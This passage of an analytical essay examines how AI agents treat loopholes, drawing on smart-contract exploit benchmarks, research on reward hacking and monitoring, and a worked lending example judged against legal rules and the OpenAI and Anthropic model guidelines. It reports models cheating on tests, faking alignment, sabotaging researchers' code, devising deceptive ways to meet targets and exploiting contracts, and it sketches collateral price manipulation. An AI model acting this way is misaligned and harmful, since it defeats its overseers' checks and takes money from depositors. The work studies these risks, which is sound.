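Researchers have mostly measured whether agents can exploit smart contracts, not whether they choose to. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent is told to find a flaw and take the money, working on a copy of the blockchain from just before an attack so that its actions don't affect the real network.

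Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, but they may have read about many of these attacks in training, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at attacks after each model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20, taking a simulated $3.7 million.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the benchmark in May with 12 attacks from 2026. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations, exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $15 million less.

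Dollar totals exaggerate some differences in skill because they depend on how much each contract happened to hold. In the December study, two contracts accounted for 92% of the money from recent attacks. But totals also reflect how much a model takes using a given flaw, which a count of successes misses. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million using the same flaw.

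OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a second benchmark, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built from flaws that human auditors had found. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting these flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. Before publishing, the designers looked for ways an agent could cheat the grader and closed the ones they found.

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) suspected that some models had already seen the answers, since most of the audits were public before the models' release. They tested agents on 22 real incidents that happened after the models' release. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but no agent carried out a profitable exploit.

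| Study | Flaws tested | Best exploit result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | 12 attacks from 2026 | Mythos Preview: all 12 |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 incidents after mid-February 2026 | None in 110 combinations of agent and incident |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Flaws from past audits | GPT-5.3-Codex: 71.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues, December 2025 | 20 attacks after June 2025 | Opus 4.5: 13 |

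The top two rows do not necessarily contradict each other, because Peng and colleagues did not test Mythos Preview and their task was harder in some respects. Their agents had to collect information from the blockchain and obtain the tokens they needed, whereas agents in the original SCONE-bench started with a million units of the network's currency and a summary of what the contract held. Each model in the May study also had eight attempts. The May results show that the failures in March were not due to a lasting limit on what agents can do.

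Xiao and colleagues also ran two models in simulation on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 altogether. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so it would have made a profit of about $218. While the researchers were working with the Security Alliance to rescue the money in one contract, an anonymous white hat recovered it and returned it to its owners. A real attacker used the other flaw to take about $1,000 four days after an agent discovered it.

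All these agents were told to exploit the contracts, so their scores are weak evidence of what an agent would do if it came across a loophole during ordinary work. Researchers could test that better by telling an agent only to earn a good return on somebody's savings. If it found a lending contract like the one that accepted Fern, they could see whether it took the money, left it alone or reported the flaw.

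### When permission changes what a model learns

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, reported an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on tests. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that Anthropic used for its own models. Training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, including dishonest ones, and the model learned to cheat.

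The model also began to do things that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a coding agent, it tried to sabotage their work, including the code for the study. Further safety training with ordinary chat questions made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

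The researchers then repeated the training, this time telling the model that gaming the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to game them, but it engaged in much less of the other misconduct.

The most likely explanation is that a model learns something about its role as well as its task. Rewarding conduct that the model associates with cheating reinforces cheating in general, unless the instructions allow that conduct, in which case gaming the tests is just a way of doing what the developer asked. Similarly, people can bluff at poker without becoming more willing to lie to their friends. This is only an analogy, but the experiment is fairly direct evidence that permission matters, because the reward for gaming the tests was the same with and without permission.

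Permission plays a similar role in the Security Alliance's safe harbour agreement, where it distinguishes a rescue from a possible theft. But the developers in the experiment were giving permission to game their own tests. A customer can't give an agent permission to get around an airline's policy, and a lender that forgot to include a check in its code hasn't given anyone permission to exploit the omission.

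Other experiments have found that training a model on minor gaming can lead to more serious gaming. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports tests on GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it. After extra training on examples of gaming that caused minor harm, successful gaming that caused serious harm rose from 28% to 78% of tasks. After training only on tasks without oversight, the rate of gaming that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%.

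All these tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the models may have learned a pattern specific to them. The evidence from ordinary models is even weaker. *Why do models task game* finds that models that cheat more as agents also tend to make up answers more often when asked impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. That could reflect a general tendency to bluff, or it could be that companies that train against one fault also train against the other.

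### Do models recognise a loophole as unintended?

A model could use a loophole because it fails to recognize the rule's purpose, or because it recognizes the purpose but gives it little weight. In 2023, Murthy and colleagues asked people and language models to judge the same stories about loopholes. Many of the models, like people, judged that using a loophole causes less trouble than refusing outright. The models were worse at recognizing why a loophole might be funny, and few could invent one. Those models are several generations old, and Opus 4.5's handling of the airline policy shows that inventing loopholes is no longer difficult.

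More recent tests suggest that recognising misconduct does not prevent it. Intelligibberish's *Gemini Leads AI Models in Violating Safety Constraints* (2026) describes a benchmark that pressured models to meet performance targets. When asked to judge actions, Grok-4.1-Fast correctly identified 93.5% of the unethical ones and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview identified 72.7%. Yet Gemini violated the benchmark's constraints 71.4% of the time. In 45 instances, models refused a direct order to act unethically but devised a deceptive way to meet the target when nobody had ordered it.

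These scores may overstate what a model takes into account while it works, because asking whether an action is unethical draws attention to an issue that a target would draw attention away from. Boonen's email in *Quoine* raised a similar difficulty, because he wrote it only after looking at the trades.

Models are also unreliable at detecting cheating by other models. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models check coding agents' records for cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 86–89% of it on the simple puzzles but only 42–50% on real software, where the larger Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case, an agent had to stop software from relying on outdated names for its settings, but the altered test required the software to give the outdated name priority. The agent followed the test and called this "backward compatibility", a common reason for keeping old features. Opus 4 accepted the explanation,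 although the change contradicted the task. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had made up the explanation or misunderstood the task.

As the parking study showed, people can see that someone has defeated a rule's purpose and still say that person didn't break the rule. A grader that records only "cheated" or "did not cheat" can't show which of these judgments a model shares.

An informal comparison of models' opinions on the airline case has the same limitation, because the models may have agreed about the policy's purpose and disagreed only about whether the airline's wishes should prevail. Opus 4.5 called the decision tough but leaned towards using the loophole to help the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 all sided with the airline.

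## What do the rulings imply for how an AI agent should treat a loophole?

An agent that has found a loophole still has to decide whether to use it, and the models that considered the airline's policy came to different answers. The rulings on smart contracts are only a partial guide for an AI agent, which has to decide beforehand what to do on somebody else's behalf. The judges were deciding whether prosecutors had proved particular charges against people who had traded for themselves.

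Suppose an investor gives an agent $5 million and tells it to maximise the return. The agent finds the lender that accepts Fern. The lender's contract still takes Fern's price from one small trading pool, has no written terms and holds $1.6 million of depositors' money. The agent could push up the price of Fern and borrow against it, as the Fern trader did, and earn the investor $1.2 million. That is a 24% return in a few minutes, while ordinary lending might earn 5% in a year.

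### What an acquittal shows

An acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove a charge. Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers defeated charges that required a material falsehood, and the agent's loan might not involve one either. But a jury convicted Jonathan Spalletta of computer fraud even though the code he used ran as written, and a civil court could order the investor to repay the money even if nobody had committed a crime. An agent would therefore be wrong about the law if it inferred from the acquittals that it could safely take the loan.

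Criminal courts also give defendants the benefit of the doubt, because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Jurors who see a 30% chance that a defendant is innocent have to acquit, but an agent that sees the same chance that a loan is legitimate should usually leave it alone. Passing up a legitimate loan makes the investor miss a profit, while going ahead with an illegitimate one imposes a loss on people who never agreed to bear it.

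Unlike Eisenberg and the brothers, who were trading against strangers, the agent has a client who has trusted it with $5 million and can't watch every trade, so it owes him more than avoiding crimes.

Fair notice, which protects people from punishment they couldn't foresee, is the hardest part of the rulings to apply to software. Nobody can jail a program, and a developer who retrains a model after it misbehaves is correcting a product. If fair notice matters only because of punishment, it doesn't apply to an agent, and the developer may train the agent to avoid conduct that no rule clearly forbids.

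However, the people behind an agent can face punishment or lawsuits over what it does, so they need to be able to predict its behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists predictability as one reason for publishing rules, along with helping people tell a bug from a feature. Telling a model clearly what is allowed may also improve training, since the model that had permission to game its tests picked up much less other misconduct. These are good reasons to give agents clear rules, but they don't show that an agent should treat every gap in the rules as permission.

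### One purchase, two loopholes

The agent could also use Fern against the investor, by exploiting a loophole in his own instruction. Suppose he had told it to maximise the account's reported value on 31 December. That afternoon the agent spends $400,000 on Fern and gets 80,000 tokens. At the new price of $25 they count as $2 million, so the account shows $6.6 million, a gain of 32%. The investor is no richer, because selling the tokens would at best bring back the $400,000.

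If the agent deposits the same tokens with the lender and borrows $1.6 million, it exploits a loophole in someone else's system, and the investor profits at the depositors' expense. Telling an agent to respect its principal's wishes rules out the year-end trick but may encourage the loan.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as employees and brokers, handles the year-end trick well. In American law, an instruction means what the agent knows the principal meant by it. If the agent doesn't know, it means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean. The investor asked for a high reported value because he assumed it would reflect real wealth, and any competent broker would know that. The printer buyers lost under a similar rule, because they knew the seller did not mean to charge S$66.

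Agents also owe their principals loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The year-end trick could be disloyal in the same way. If the company running the agent took 10% of reported gains, it would earn $160,000 from a gain that didn't exist.

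An agent's loyalty to the investor doesn't protect the lender's depositors, and a very loyal agent might be the most dangerous kind for them. Outsiders have to rely on the principle that agents remain responsible for their own wrongs even when they follow orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes legal scholars' explanation that principals could otherwise profit unjustly from harm their agents did to others. The Fern loan fits that description, but the principle applies only if the loan is wrongful. That depends on the laws on theft, fraud and computer damage rather than on agency law, and the answer is uncertain.

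A human broker who took the loan would also risk her own savings and freedom. A program has neither to lose, so any restraint has to come from its design or from the liability of the people who build or run it.

### Follow the letter

The simplest policy is for the agent to do whatever its instructions and the contract's code allow, and for the people who wrote them to fix any loopholes. This makes the agent predictable and leaves the important decisions to people. An agent that guesses at hidden wishes may guess wrong, and whoever wrote a rule is usually best placed to fix it. Under this policy, the agent performs the year-end trick and takes the loan. The investor then learns to ask for money instead of reported value, and the lender learns to use a better price.

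Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's goals with a contract between people to explain why better drafting can't close every loophole. Contracts usually have gaps, because nobody can foresee every circumstance, covering even the foreseeable ones takes time and money, and some things are impossible to describe precisely or to verify. Even an agreement that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in specifying an AI system's rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

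Adding rules can make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic models in which paying people for what is easy to measure diverts their effort from what is hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving. An agent can also learn from a precise limit exactly what it has to get around. If the investor forbids an agent to spend more than $5,000 in any one pool, the agent can obey the letter of the rule and pay a second agent to spend the rest.

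The claim that losses teach people to write better rules also assumes that the person who lost money wrote the rule. The investor did write his instruction, but the depositors didn't write the lending contract, and most of them couldn't have read it.

### Follow the evident intent

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would prefer AI systems to fill gaps in their instructions as people fill gaps in contracts. In their example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A human worker whose contract doesn't cover vases either walks round it. She knows that she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, so she treats the contract as if it contained a term against breaking things. The investor's instruction likewise has an unwritten term against inflating the account's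 reported value.

Listing all these terms in advance would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to be able to consult the norms of the people around them. Those norms can change the answer even for the vase, since people wouldn't mind it being broken if the boxes held medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest that AI systems could borrow lawyers' methods for filling gaps, such as comparing earlier decisions and asking what a provision is for. They cite *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which uses lawyers' interpretive rules to resolve ambiguities in the written principles that guide a model. These methods can narrow a disagreement, but the judges in *Quoine* still split.

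An agent may also mistake its own preferences for someone else's intent. The students in Flanagan and colleagues' experiment gave much more weight to a rule's purpose when that purpose was good, and a model that learned from human writing could do the same.

The policy also has to specify whose intent counts. If only the investor's intent counts, the agent needs to know whether he would welcome $1.2 million made this way, and some investors would. If the lender's intent counts too, the agent still can't respect all of the lender's wishes, because lenders want high interest and borrowers are entitled to look for low rates.

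An agent could reasonably distinguish between what the other side hopes for and the condition on which the other side agreed to deal. If the agent buys Fern cheaply from someone who undervalues it, it only disappoints the seller's hopes. If it borrows against collateral whose price it has just artificially raised, it defeats the depositors' condition for offering their money, that real collateral would cover every loan.

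### Stop, disclose and ask

An agent that isn't sure can stop, explain what it has found and ask. Kolt and colleagues note that human agents sometimes have a legal obligation to seek clarification from their principals. Even if all $5 million sat idle for a day while the agent waited for an answer, the investor would lose only about $700 in interest at 5% a year. Giving GPT-5 an easy way to ask for help also sharply reduced its cheating on impossible software tasks.

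Asking too many questions is useless, however, because someone who gets 200 requests a day will start approving them unread. Even a single warning can fail if, like Citibank's, it leaves out the amount. In a useful question, the agent would state the amount, who would lose it and whether anyone could reverse the payment.

An agent that often asks questions isn't necessarily trustworthy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether an AI system's willingness to seek human input could be a sign that its goals match its designers'. They point out that a system could exploit this test by asking about decisions where human intervention would barely set back its own goals and acting alone on the others.

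It also matters whom the agent asks. The investor can explain what he meant by "maximise", but he stands to gain $1.2 million and has no authority over the depositors' money. The lender's developers can better speak for the depositors, but the investor may not want the agent to tell them about a profitable opportunity. Publishing the flaw would be worse, since any reader could exploit it before the developers fixed it. The agent should probably tell the investor first and then, if he agrees, warn the developers privately. If he doesn't agree, the agent can still decline to take the loan.

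### Obey the law as an outer limit

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Law-Following AI* that as AI agents improve, they will be able to do more things that would be illegal if a person did them. They propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit their principals. Kolt and colleagues call compliance with the law a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, which leaves room for stricter standards. They prefer laws to a company's private rules because, in a democracy, laws come from a public process that people can accept as legitimate.

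Laws impose duties on persons, so strictly speaking an AI agent has no law to obey. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. Legislators could change this, or developers could, as Kolt and colleagues suggest, have agents follow the rules that would bind a human in the same position. That second approach is fairly simple for rules about outward conduct, but harder for offences such as theft, which in many countries require dishonesty, because nobody has settled what it would mean for a program to be dishonest.

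The agent would also have to work out which country's law to follow. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the places where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where the people it affects live. The investor might live in Paris, where a court acquitted the Platypus attacker, while the servers are in Virginia and the depositors are all over the world. Burglary is illegal in all these places, but the law on exploiting smart contracts is often unsettled.

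Much depends on whether the agent treats the law as a rule or as a price. If a court made the investor return the $1.6 million, he would get back Fern worth $80,000 after spending $400,000 on it, so he would lose $320,000. Write q for the chance of this happening. Ignoring legal fees and criminal penalties, the expected profit in dollars is

1,200,000 × (1 − q) − 320,000 × q = 1,200,000 − 1,520,000 × q

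This stays positive until q reaches about 79%, so an agent that only weighed the cost of losing would take the loan even if it expected the depositors to have a 75% chance of winning in court. Kolt and colleagues instead discuss designing agents to accept the law as a standard for their own conduct, so that they don't look for creative ways around it.

They also concede that an AI system that exploits legal loopholes may not differ much from a lawyer who does so for a client. But professional rules stop lawyers from making frivolous claims, and a lawyer can take on only a limited number of cases. An AI agent can search thousands of smart contracts cheaply, as GPT-5 did. Legislators may have tolerated some loophole-hunting because it took so much human effort, and tolerating it at that scale could lead to very large losses.

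Strict obedience to the law has drawbacks too. A self-driving car that never broke the speed limit, even in a medical emergency, would be worse than a sensible human driver. Kolt and colleagues also think a well-designed system should refuse to carry out laws that support slavery or genocide. With a lending contract, though, the greater danger is that the law permits too much.

### Changing one fact at a time

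The table shows what an agent would do with the Fern loan under each of these policies alone. "Evident intent" here includes both the lender's and the investor's intent.

| Change to the example | Letter | Evident intent | Stop and ask | Law as limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the loan | Refuses | Tells the investor and waits | Probably refuses, though the law is unsettled |
| Terms forbid moving the price of one's collateral | Refuses, unless the wording has a gap | Refuses | Has little to ask | Refuses |
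| Lender invites attacks on its contract | Does whatever the invitation allows | Tests the flaw and returns the money | Confirms the limits first | Stays within the invitation |
| Investor approves | Takes the loan | Refuses | Takes the loan | Probably refuses |
| Depositors may have accepted the risk | Takes the loan | Has no clear answer | Asks the lender | Has a weaker reason to refuse |

Written terms could give prosecutors the false statement they lacked against Eisenberg. They could also bind the investor, even if he never read them, because an agreement that an agent makes within its authority binds the principal. But terms can have loopholes too. If they cover only what "the borrower" does, an agent that follows them to the letter can still move the price from a second account.

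Suppose instead that the lender invites anyone to attack its contract, return the money and collect 10% of it. The agent now has the lender's permission and could earn $160,000. It still needs the investor's permission, because he asked it to invest his money, not to test software with it. Other people could sell Fern into the pool while the price was high, which could cost him $320,000. Running the attack on a copy of the blockchain would demonstrate the flaw without that risk. The agent also has to check what the invitation allows. The Security Alliance's safe harbour agreement, for example, permits rescuing money but not starting an attack.

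The investor can accept a risk to his own $400,000, and an agent that takes the loan with his approval isn't disloyal to him. But he can't consent for the depositors, so his approval would settle the matter only if all the deposits were his. The main weakness of relying on questions alone is that once the investor, who stands to profit, says yes, the agent has no reason left to refuse.

Sometimes the lender's purpose is unclear. Suppose the lender states on its website that depositors earn 40% a year and "bear all price risk". That might refer to ordinary falls in the price of Fern, or the contract might be a game in which depositors bet that nobody will attack it. The agent should ask the lender and leave the money alone if nobody replies. It can still take the loan later if the lender says yes, but undoing a loan could cost the investor $320,000.

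### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, combines several of these policies. Its chain of command ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. If instructions conflict, OpenAI wants the model to prioritise "the letter and spirit" of the higher-ranking one. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules, which include avoiding behaviour that could violate laws.

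An October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec put more emphasis on intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The revised document has five central values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is minimising harm, which includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and the depositors' loss would be easy to foresee.

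According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that only follows instructions literally is of little use in cases its users didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgment in place of theirs. The model should check with people when they might not endorse a request on reflection. It also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating. That rule would stop the agent from paying a second agent to get around the first agent's spending limit.

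Under another rule, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless its instructions explicitly say otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects. That seems right, because an agent that took the loan believing the money was fake would be mistaken about the main effect of its action, not a side effect. Mowshowitz also regrets that users can now override a separate rule on controlling side effects. The investor could therefore tell an OpenAI agent to be less careful about side effects, but he couldn't authorize it to break the law.

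OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, either. An agent that drained the contract to keep the depositors' money safe, as the white hats did with The DAO, would be acting on its own view of the public good. If it reported the flaw instead, people could decide whether to drain the contract.

Anthropic guides its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), an earlier version focused on explicit principles and guardrails, while the January 2026 version relies more on judgment in particular situations. It still contains hard constraints, such as never providing meaningful help with a biological attack (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reports that the constitution distinguishes several principals whose instructions Claude should weigh, including Anthropic, the businesses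 that build on its models, and end users.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Outsiders can check whether a model followed a rule more easily than whether it acted with good character, but somebody has to think of the rule first. A model with good judgment might turn down the Fern loan even without a rule about collateral. But a model that relies on its own judgment may also act on sympathies its principal doesn't share, as Opus 4.5 apparently did when it helped customers get around the airline's policy.

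Writing such a document doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its released models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. One reason it gave is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on. A lending contract with no terms and a price anyone can move could easily be one of those situations.
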